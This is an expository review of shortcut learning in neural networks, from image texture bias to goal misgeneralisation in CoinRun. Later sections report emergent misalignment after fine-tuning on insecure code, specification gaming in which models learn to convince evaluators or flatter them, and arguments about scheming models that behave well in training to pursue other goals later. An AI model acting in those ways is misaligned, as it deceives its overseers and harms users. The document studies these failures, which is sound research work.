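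### Why the two tests can disagree

Tests that put two features in conflict and tests that suppress one feature also measure different things. Suppose that shape and texture are each +1 or −1 and that both always match the label in ordinary pictures. A model adds them with fixed weights and gives the sign of the sum as its answer. Completely suppressing a feature sets it to 0.

| Model's output | Shape and texture conflict | Texture suppressed | Shape suppressed |
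|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × texture + shape | Follows texture | Always right | Always right |
| Texture only | Follows texture | Chance | Always right |
| 2 × shape + texture | Follows shape | Always right | Always right |

The conflict test cannot distinguish a model that prefers texture from one that can use only texture. The suppression test can, but it gives the same result for a model that prefers texture and a model that prefers shape. For example, a network with the output 2 × texture + shape would look strongly texture-biased on the cat with elephant skin, but it would lose no accuracy when the texture was smoothed away, because it could still use shape. So the older results and the new ones can both be correct.

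The suppression test is the better guide when a model will sometimes be given images that lack texture, such as blurred pictures. Designers need the conflict test if texture will sometimes point to the wrong class.

### Recognising a silhouette

A three-by-three shuffle leaves large pieces of an object intact, so it is a mild test of global shape. A study published in *iScience* in September 2026 used a harder test. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks that varied widely in design and training method. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, some became patches of texture, such as fur, without an outline, and others became many small objects packed side by side, which keeps the inner details but destroys the usual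 outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

The result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one design, given the number of networks tested. But a network that fails on silhouettes may either lack a representation of global shape or have one that solid black regions disrupt because they are rare in photographs.

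*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) examines another weakness of the older images, which look flat because they are silhouettes filled with texture. The researchers made test images from three-dimensional computer models so they could include or leave out cues such as shading. When the outer contour was the only shape cue, five top-performing networks classified the object by its shape in 35 per cent of trials and by its texture in 27 per cent. People were right in 87 per cent of trials when asked for the shape and in 56 per cent when asked for the texture.

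From these figures, the paper calculates a texture bias of 44 per cent for the networks, which is about 27 / (27 + 35). This ratio excludes the nearly 40 per cent of trials in which the networks named neither the shape nor the texture. The same calculation would give 39 per cent for people, but their task was different because they knew which feature to report. The more robust finding is that people named the shape more often than the networks named either the shape or the texture.

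Researchers disagree about the cause of this gap. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which pass information through their layers in one direction only, are texture-biased because of their architecture. On this view, more data or more varied images will not help, and the solution requires new architectures that combine information from the whole image. The two ResNet-50s are evidence against the strongest version of this claim, though they differ mainly in how well they perform without local shape.

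Doshi (2025) tested contour integration, the ability to join separate edge fragments that line up into one long outline. Standard feed-forward convolutional networks trained to recognise objects could not do this in a human-like way, but they could after fine-tuning (further training on the task). The networks had lacked the feature, although their architecture could support it. Training can also produce good perception of three-dimensional shape. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) found that networks trained on image sequences from several viewpoints, together with information about the viewer's own movement, matched human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception, which is a different task from naming a silhouette.

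These results suggest that models trained in the ordinary way on labelled photographs often don't learn to use global shape, probably because small pieces of shape and texture are enough to identify most of the pictures. They do not show that the architecture prevents models from learning to use it.

### Colour in medical images

The features a network relies on also depend on the type of images it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on each of five medical image collections and five collections of satellite and aerial images, then repeated the suppression tests. To compare results across collections, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and performance on the original images scored 1.

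Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical collections, except for a collection of chest X-rays, which are already grey. Suppressing texture had a moderate effect on tissue slides and blood cells but little on images of retinas and skin. Texture mattered much more on satellite and aerial images, perhaps because classes such as fields and residential areas look like repeated patterns. Shuffling reduced performance less on medical, satellite and aerial images than on ordinary photographs.

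Colour is part of the diagnosis for some skin and tissue diseases, so a network that relies on it has not necessarily learned a shortcut. But the colour of a tissue slide also depends on the stain and the scanner. Converting the slide to grey removes both the diagnostic colour and the colour differences caused by the laboratory, so a fall in accuracy does not show which the network had used. To find out, researchers would have to change the stain on the same tissue, or test the network on slides from laboratories that stain differently.

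This is also a reason to be cautious about remedies that push every network to rely on shape. Burgert and colleagues cite a warning from earlier work on skin lesions that this may be counterproductive in medicine, where the useful features are hard to separate.

### Predicting which algorithm will win

In medical images, it is hard to change a suspected spurious feature and be sure that the right answer stays the same. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* describes a case outside perception where researchers could do this. They trained a model to predict how often one optimisation algorithm would beat another at finding the lowest value of an unknown function. The model's input was 59 numbers that summarised a sample of 500 points from the function.

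Both algorithms search by checking only whether one point is lower than another, not by how much, so they treat a function with the values 1, 2 and 100 at three points the same as one with the values 1, 50 and 100. The spacing of the values therefore does not affect which algorithm wins. It may still help a model identify which function it has been given, which is useful because the training and test problems are variants of the same 24 functions.

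The researchers randomly stretched and squeezed the values of the test functions without changing their order, a procedure they call the Rubber Ruler Test. When they reran both algorithms, the win rates were identical on all 240 test problems, but the model's R² fell from 0.85 to 0.23. R² measures how much of the variation a model predicts. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse. Four more rounds of random stretching gave R² values between −0.04 and 0.13.

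Of the 59 input numbers, 36 depend only on the positions of the points or on the order of their values, so stretching does not change them. A model trained on those 36 alone had an R² of 0.45 both before and after stretching. The full model had the same 36 numbers but scored lower after stretching, so relying on the other 23 must have made it less accurate than it could have been.

A second comparison gives stronger evidence of this. When the researchers replaced the values with their ranks (lowest, second lowest and so on) before calculating the summary, R² was 0.66 both before and after stretching. When they gave a model both summaries, it scored about as well as the value-based model on the original problems but no more than 0.25 on the stretched ones. Its inputs included the information it needed, in a form a model could learn from, but training led it to rely on the other inputs.

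An ordinary held-out test would have led to the wrong choice of model here, because the rank-based model scored lowest on the original problems. This is what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure, since using the spurious information improves accuracy on the training distribution.

The direct evidence comes from one pair of algorithms on functions of ten variables. Even the rank-based model had not learned a general relation between functions and algorithms. When the researchers tested on a function after leaving all its variants out of training, R² was −0.16 or lower in every condition.

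### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

Language models can associate a topic with the way people usually phrase sentences about it. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues study this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) using syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun. In their opening example, a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense with a similar grammatical pattern.

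To create the association deliberately, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples. These covered 17 kinds of relation, such as the country of a place or the genre of a creative work. Each relation had its own template. Statements about countries, for example, connected the two names with "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with".

They then tested the models with edited prompts. Some edits kept the template but replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech. Others paraphrased the prompt, which changed the template but kept the meaning. They also applied all of these edits to prompts that used the template of a different relation, such as a question about a country in the pattern that training had used only for genres. These are the accuracies of the largest model, which has 13 billion weights.

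| Wording of the prompt | Relation's own template | Another relation's template |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model answered most of the paraphrased prompts correctly, so it had learned the facts, but it often failed to produce them when the prompt had the wrong template. Antonyms made no difference with the usual template, although they should have changed the meaning. A larger model was no less dependent on the template, as the version with 1 billion weights lost 0.51 when the template changed and the version with 13 billion lost 0.54.

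Two details make it less clear that the models follow syntax. Random words reduced accuracy to 0.13 even though they preserved the sequence of parts of speech, so the sequence alone was not enough. The model may have relied on something closer to familiar wording, much of which remains when only the key words change. Also, Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral templates that do not mention countries or genres. If the data contain both a person's birthplace and occupation, only the template determines which one is the correct answer. It was then reasonable for the model to learn to rely on the template, and a prompt with the wrong template may have no clear right answer.

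They also looked for the same shortcut in models they had not fine-tuned, using two collections of tasks. In one, the model classifies the sentiment of a short text as positive, negative or neutral, and in the other it decides whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers did not know which combinations of text and template each model had been trained on, so they counted a combination as familiar if the model answered it correctly in its original wording and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then edited the wording. When they substituted synonyms, accuracy on the sentiment task was 0.85 for familiar and 0.48 for unfamiliar combinations in OLMo-2-7B, and 0.69 and 0.36 in GPT-4o.

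This way of sorting produces some of the difference by itself. If a model gets a text wrong because the text is ambiguous or the instruction is confusing, it will probably get it wrong again after a word is replaced with a synonym, whatever it has learned about syntax. The method also uses few examples. Llama-4-Maverick's sentiment scores are all multiples of a sixth or a ninth, which suggests that each comes from only a handful of answers. On the other task, that model's accuracy barely changed between familiar and unfamiliar combinations, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that it had memorised the answers.

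By Shaib and colleagues' own criteria, a model that relies on syntax should also do well on familiar templates filled with antonyms or random words. In the sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B scored only 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words, which looks more like reliance on particular words. It is the only tested model known to have trained on the two collections, so the explanation remains speculative for GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick, as Shaib and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The experiment with controlled training data is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach this kind of shortcut, but the tests of finished models are weak evidence that it is common, and they do not show how the stronger models of 2026 behave.

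### How to establish that a model relies on a feature

The most direct method is a counterfactual edit, which changes one feature of an input and leaves everything else alone. Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted a source tag onto a picture of a car and the model's answer changed to "horse", which showed that the tag affected that answer. Changing only one feature is difficult. Stretching the values of a function meets this requirement unusually well, because the researchers who did this could rerun the algorithms and confirm that the right answer was the same. Nobody can change the grammar of a sentence and be certain that its meaning, tone and difficulty are unchanged.

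Shah and colleagues randomised coordinates of their artificial data across the whole dataset. This measures a feature's average importance, but it can miss a feature that has substitutes. Suppose a model adds up three spurious inputs, x₃ + x₄ + x₅, and each of them equals the label in training. Randomising any one of them never changes an answer, because the other two outweigh it. Testing them one at a time would suggest that the model uses none of them, but randomising all three reduces accuracy to chance. In medical images, the stain, the scanner and the file format could all indicate the same hospital, and so substitute for one another.

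Measuring only accuracy can also miss a feature that affects just the model's confidence. If the output is 2x₁x₂ + x₃, randomising x₃ leaves every answer correct, but the margin falls from 3 to 1 whenever x₃ disagrees with the label. The margin is therefore worth measuring too.

Researchers can also train a probe, a small model that is often a linear classifier, to predict a feature from the network's internal activations. A probe can help determine whether a network lacks the core feature, but it cannot show that the network uses a feature. For example, a network might have two hidden units, one that computes x₃ and one that computes x₁x₂, and output five times the first plus zero times the second. A probe can predict x₁x₂ from the hidden layer with perfect accuracy, but the network's prediction is always x₃. Similarly, Burgert and colleagues cite studies that found shape information in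 the deeper layers of convolutional networks, although the networks did not consistently use it to classify images.

A probe may find a feature that the network never computed. The random features model described earlier is in effect a linear probe on an untrained layer, and with enough hidden units it can learn x₁x₂ from random combinations of the bits. In that case, training the probe produced the feature. To detect this, researchers can fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network and see whether it does equally well.

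The probe's training data must also include examples in which x₃ and x₁x₂ differ. If the two are equal in every example, a probe for x₁x₂ can succeed by the same kind of shortcut, reading x₃ instead. A failed probe does not show that the network lacks the feature, because the network may encode it in a way that a linear classifier cannot read.

Researchers can test whether the network uses what a probe has found by changing the activations and observing the output. In the network with two hidden units, reversing the sign of the x₁x₂ unit changes none of the answers, while reversing the sign of the x₃ unit changes all of them.

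## From wrong inputs to wrong goals

Most of the models described so far give one answer per input. An agent chooses a series of actions, so a shortcut can make it competently pursue the wrong goal. Agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives a numerical reward for certain outcomes and training adjusts the weights so that the agent collects more reward. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, the rewards cannot determine which one the agent will pursue elsewhere, just as four training rows could not determine which of 16 functions a model would learn.

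### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

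"Go to the coin" is the intended function here, and "go right" is the shortcut. The two agree in every training level, so the minority share is zero. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents missed it far less often, and larger shares helped more. Even without any such levels, the agent missed the coin less often than a policy that treats it as invisible would, so it had not ignored the coin completely. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

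Two per cent is small compared with the 10 per cent minority share at which the XOR network was still copying x₃. But Qiu and colleagues found that networks trained on fresh examples eventually learned the core feature even when the share was 1 per cent. CoinRun levels vary so much that memorising a few of them does not help an agent, and a coin may also be easier to learn than a product of several bits.

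The agents had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow, and the two learned different proxies for the coin from the same rewards. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest when the agent was touching the wall. To see whether the actor had learned the same proxy, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right.

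Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three mazes.

| Maze | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Find the yellow diagonal line | One yellow line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

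In the first maze, the agent kept using location even when the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, and stopped only when that region was quite large. In the third, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, but keys were scarce in training, so an agent that collected as many as possible did well. It also had keys to aim for more often than chests.

The agent's behaviour in the second maze is an error only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the training data do not settle that. Agents also do not always prefer colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour, then let them choose between pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. The choices were fairly coherent, in that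 a single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted the favourite in about 90 per cent of the rest.

Most of these agents had trained on one goal and then another, and the first goal still affected their choices after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the agent valued the second goal's new feature much less. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, because once an agent can earn the reward using one feature, training does little to teach it another.

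### Competent, correctly rewarded and still wrong

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say that goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well, without tuning. The definition excludes failures where the model has lost its abilities in the new setting. It does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

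In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed each time. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of competence. When they instead gave it a partner that always chose a wrong order, it navigated the obstacles well but followed the partner into repeated penalties, doing far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included the rewards it had just received, so it had the information to notice the mistake.

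The rewards in this example were correct, unlike in specification gaming, where the designers reward the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case of specification gaming in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at answering correctly. More varied training situations would not remove this kind of error, because the feedback itself rewards the unwanted behaviour.

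It can be hard to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal from correct feedback or the feedback itself was wrong. InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have contained few harmful requests, so the goal "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model had learned what the feedback rewarded.

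Several of their other examples resemble the case of the input bit that never varies. In one game, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on games of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them. In games of 200 steps, they destroyed the monsters early but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone and did not make this mistake. In another example, Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten arithmetic problems in which it had to ask the user for two unknown values. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

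### Why average reward tolerates a proxy

In the original CoinRun training set, no level separated the two goals. Training sets often contain a few levels that do. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse when those few are enough. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than an amount C. The share of distinguishing levels in training, λ, corresponds to the minority share.

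Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over the training levels, but never perfectly. Suppose total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy whose average is within ε of the best possible. The first theorem is that if λ is no larger than ε, at least one policy within this tolerance pursues the proxy everywhere.

A policy that is best for the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and, because rewards lie between 0 and 1, at most 1 in distinguishing levels. Its average loss in training is therefore at most λ, which is within the tolerance. If a share β of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, its average loss there is more than βC. For example, if λ is 0.01, C is 0.8 and all levels in deployment are distinguishing, the average loss is at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.8 in deployment.

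The alternative is to minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between the reward a policy earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there. An imagined adversary picks the levels where a policy's regret is highest, and training looks for the policy that minimises that regret. The second theorem is that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns within ε of the best possible true reward in deployment, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training.

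This follows because the policy's observations identify the level. Some policy is therefore optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and hence in any mixture of levels. The policy in the numerical example has a regret of more than 0.8 in some levels, so it is not within ε of the minimum if ε is small.

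The two theorems use the same ε, but coming within 0.02 of the optimum in the worst level is much harder than doing so on average. Training on average reward would also rule out the proxy if it came close enough to the optimum, because a policy with an average loss of ε can lose at most ε/λ per distinguishing level. With λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, that limit is 0.1.

Maximising the reward in the worst level wouldn't work either. If some mazes have no path to the cheese, an adversary could pick those, and every policy would earn nothing and look equally good. Regret is zero in such a maze, because no policy could have done better.

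### Finding the levels that matter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in small mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. Agents trained with the standard method, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, learned the proxy in two of the three environments unless about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, where a dish usually marked the cheese's position, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this, so CoinRun's 2 per cent is not a general threshold.

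The regret-based methods store levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on them repeatedly. One method also creates new levels by making small random changes to the stored ones. When the cheese was usually in the corner and 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing levels, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned to find the cheese, and some methods succeeded with much smaller shares. The methods increased the share of distinguishing levels automatically, so the designers did not have to know what the proxy was.

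However, estimating regret requires knowing the best possible reward in a level. The researchers either calculated this exactly or used the highest reward the agent had earned there. With the exact calculation, the editing method avoided the proxy in all three environments at every non-zero share tested. With the other estimate, it did worse than standard training in the environment with keys and chests. If the agent had never opened many chests in a level, its estimated regret there was low, so the method missed the levels most needed for training.

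The methods also fail when training contains no distinguishing levels and the edits can't create them. The theorem assumes the designers can provide a correct reward in those levels, which may be difficult if they have never thought of the situation.

### Training that cannot tell two goals apart

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call training ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every training distribution. They say the objectives diverge substantially if, in some other distribution, every optimal policy for the second does very badly on the first.

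Their lemma concerns a training method that may produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If training does not distinguish the intended objective from a substantially different one, the method may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective in new situations. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because such an agent also performs optimally in training. The lemma does not give a probability, and it ignores the biases of real training, which may make an agent with one objective far more likely than an agent with the other.

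One example is a model trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. If all the training labels are right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. These predictions differ only on code whose errors are too subtle for the engineer to find, and the engineer cannot label that code correctly.

If the engineer also makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern a model can learn, every agent that performs optimally must predict the engineer's conclusions, including the wrong ones. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, this is a structural failure, whereas training with only correct labels leaves the task underspecified.

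### One bad habit and many others

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that models trained this way began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It occurred in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and in 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise with secure code, or with insecure code presented as teaching material, so insecure code alone does not explain it.

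Other narrow data, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice, have similar effects. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, produced broad misalignment by training models to stop refusing requests in a single domain. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum to check that the cause was not a peculiarity of AI-written text. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but even the popular ones caused some.

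The size of the effect depends on details that should not matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when other judges scored the same answers, and calls the reason for the broad effect an open question.

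### Is the broad solution a shortcut?

In the fine-tuning data, as in a training set with a frozen bit, one input never changes. Let c be +1 if the user asks for code and −1 otherwise, and let the output be +1 for bad behaviour and −1 for good behaviour. A model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well computes c. Every fine-tuning example has c = +1, so a model that always outputs +1 fits the data equally well. This constant function is also the min-degree interpolator, which linear networks approached in the experiments where the target was a single frozen bit.

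But those networks started with small random weights, whereas a fine-tuned model already behaved well on nearly all requests before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could preserve that behaviour and change only the model's answers about code. Explaining the result as a preference for simple functions therefore requires showing that the broad *change* is easier to make than the narrow one.

Some evidence suggests that a broadly misaligned solution is easier to reach than a narrow one. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found the broad solution much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. They also trained a model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the data equally well with less broad misalignment, but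 found no substantial difference. A narrow solution might still exist, since they varied only the schedule and used one model and dataset for this search.

The change may be easy because the model already has a suitable feature. Nadaf looked for one in a model with 14 billion weights before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after an instruction describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how the internal activations differed. The main directions of difference in four unrelated domains, including code, overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would.

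Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero, and adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. Blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. However, blocking these directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment does not show that a model without them would have learned the narrow solution instead.

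However, in Nadaf's smaller model, the contrast that Betley and colleagues had found between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material was absent, or even reversed, after 375 training steps. Models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the teaching version 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, although the first step on the insecure code had pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than the first step on the teaching version.

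In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features associated with sarcasm, deception and manipulation in the four models they studied. Artificially strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models restored almost normal behaviour. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on them did. The models may therefore have learned these concepts from fiction, but they seem to need training in the form of a conversation to apply them to their own answers.

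Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training, which Zhang and colleagues note even harmless data can do to some extent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play distinct characters. In that study, models' questionnaire answers moved towards the extremes of the scale after harmful fine-tuning. If such damage fully explained emergent misalignment, the behaviour would be a side effect of training rather than a learned rule, and the comparison with shortcuts would fail.

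Nadaf tested a version of this question by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains. Training on the mixture caused more misalignment than merging four models trained on one domain each, even after allowing for the greater variety of the data. If broad misalignment were only a side effect of training on each domain, mixing them should have added little beyond the effect of merging. The result fits the idea that bad answers in several domains are stronger evidence of a generally bad speaker than bad answers in one.

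A shortcut account also predicts that adding good answers to ordinary questions should remove misbehaviour on those questions. The added data rule out misbehaving on every input, but they leave open where the boundary between good and bad behaviour lies. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues with this result. Mixing in other data hid the misalignment from general tests, but it remained on prompts that resembled the harmful training examples.

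Emergent misalignment therefore has two elements of shortcut learning, a gap in the data and a tendency to rely on whatever the model can most easily use. It differs because the training answers are bad. Malice may be the best explanation of malicious code, so a model that infers a malicious speaker from those examples has not necessarily mistaken a spurious feature for a core one. Its error is to apply that inference to every other request.

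### Counting the goals that fit

Any finite amount of training is compatible with many goals, most of which are presumably not what the designers want. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general argument based on this fact. If training picks from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then it is much more likely to pick an X. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, applied this argument to scheming, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. A model that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals, whereas almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer. In this sense there are more possible schemers, so we should expect training to find one unless something favours non-schemers.

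Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems with 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training set has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions are wrong on nearly every other problem, but the network generalised to new ones. Networks can represent functions that generalise badly, since researchers have deliberately trained some that fit the training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training avoids such functions.

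Belrose and Pope conclude that counting outcomes is valid only if they are all equally likely, and that training does not make them equally likely. They also reject the idea that a goal is a separate component whose content training selects from a long list. In their view, a goal is a way of describing behaviour, and the behaviour comes from the training data. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at about 0.1 per cent or less.

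The first reply is to count weight settings instead of functions, because a simple function corresponds to more settings than a complex one. Suppose 1,000 wrong rules and the intended one all fit the data, and the intended rule takes up 2,000 times as much of the weight space as each wrong rule. A learner that picks at random among the weight settings that fit would choose the intended rule two times in three, even though the wrong rules outnumber it 1,000 to 1. But if just one wrong rule took up eight times as much space as the intended rule, the learner would choose that one 84 per cent of the time, and the number of other wrong rules would hardly matter.

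Commenters on the essay disagreed about what remains of the argument after this correction. One asked what counting adds if simplicity supplies the weights. Another answered that, even with sensible weights, the unwanted rules that fit the data far outweigh the wanted ones. A third argued that counting and simplicity are equivalent, since a program that takes its goal from random bits in memory is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness". On this view, a preference for short descriptions favours an arbitrary goal. But deception requires a model to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, so a learner that also penalises computation would be less likely to produce it.

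The commenters also discussed CoinRun. Astronomically many strange rules fit a training set in which 2 per cent of the coins are in random places, but the agents mostly learned to go to the coin. This is evidence against the unweighted count. The original agents are equally good evidence against the idea that generalising well means learning the intended goal, because they did well on new levels similar to their training levels and still ran past the coin. The addition network is similarly limited as evidence if its test problems came from the same distribution as its training problems. In both versions of CoinRun, the result depends on which *simple* rules fit the data. The agent learns "go right" when that rule fits. When a few levels rule it out, the agent apparently learns the next simplest rule, "go to the coin".

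We can learn less about scheming from CoinRun, though. A schemer would behave correctly in every training level to serve a later goal, so adding levels would not expose it. Scheming requires an agent that understands its own training and can plan around it, and the CoinRun agents could do neither.

### Concepts a pretrained model already has

An agent trained from random weights has to learn what a coin is, while "go right" takes almost no learning. A language model has read a great deal about honesty and helpfulness before anyone trains it to be an assistant, so it may need little further training to learn the intended concept. Pretraining would then have shortened the intended rule, as Marty and colleagues suggest. In the networks that Lim and colleagues tested on dogs and cats, for example, pretraining made the true labels more available than the animals' colour. An example from language,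 given in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, is that assistants trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages, though "follow instructions in English" would have fitted the training data too.

The experiments on emergent misalignment support the idea that pretrained models have such broad concepts, but also show that the available concept can be a bad one. The same models contained both the features that produced bad behaviour and the features that Vetter and colleagues adjusted to restore good behaviour. Fine-tuning may select between them, and 6,000 examples of insecure code can be enough to select the wrong ones. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found in artificial tasks that misalignment spread further across domains when the model had learned the task well beforehand.

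Concepts that are easy to learn also do not help if the feedback rewards something else. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, argues that a model with the intended values often would not get the lowest training loss. If human raters reward flattery, for example, a nice model that flatters will score better than a nice model that doesn't. This is another structural failure, and more ratings of the same kind would strengthen the preference for flattery.

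The essay adds that a capable model tends to correct flaws in its abilities but not in its values. Suppose a model has learned in training to begin its answers to logarithm problems with a 2. When it uses such an answer to design a bridge, the calculation goes wrong, and the model can trace the error. A model that has learned to make people dependent on it gets no such signal, because this flaw doesn't make its plans fail. The essay offers no experiments to support the claim. A model that valued its designers' intentions strongly enough might look for such flaws itself, but training would first have to produce that value, using the same imperfect feedback.

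## Training methods that change which features a model uses

In the three-bit table, x₁x₂ and x₃ are equal in all four training rows, so the same data fits whether the intended function is x₁x₂ or x₃. A training method that receives only those rows works the same way in both cases, so it must produce the wrong function in at least one of them. Every method that prevents shortcuts therefore relies on extra information or an assumption. For example, the symmetry regulariser used knowledge of the intended function, minimax regret needs correct rewards in levels that separate two goals, and margin control assumes that no example should have a much larger margin than the rest.

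### Two explanations for the same data

Even when a spurious feature sometimes fails to match the label, the data may not show which feature is spurious. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset with two binary features, A and B. Feature A matches the label in 75 per cent of examples and feature B in 85 per cent. The data come equally from two environments, such as two hospitals, but nobody recorded which examples came from which. At least two processes could have produced this dataset.

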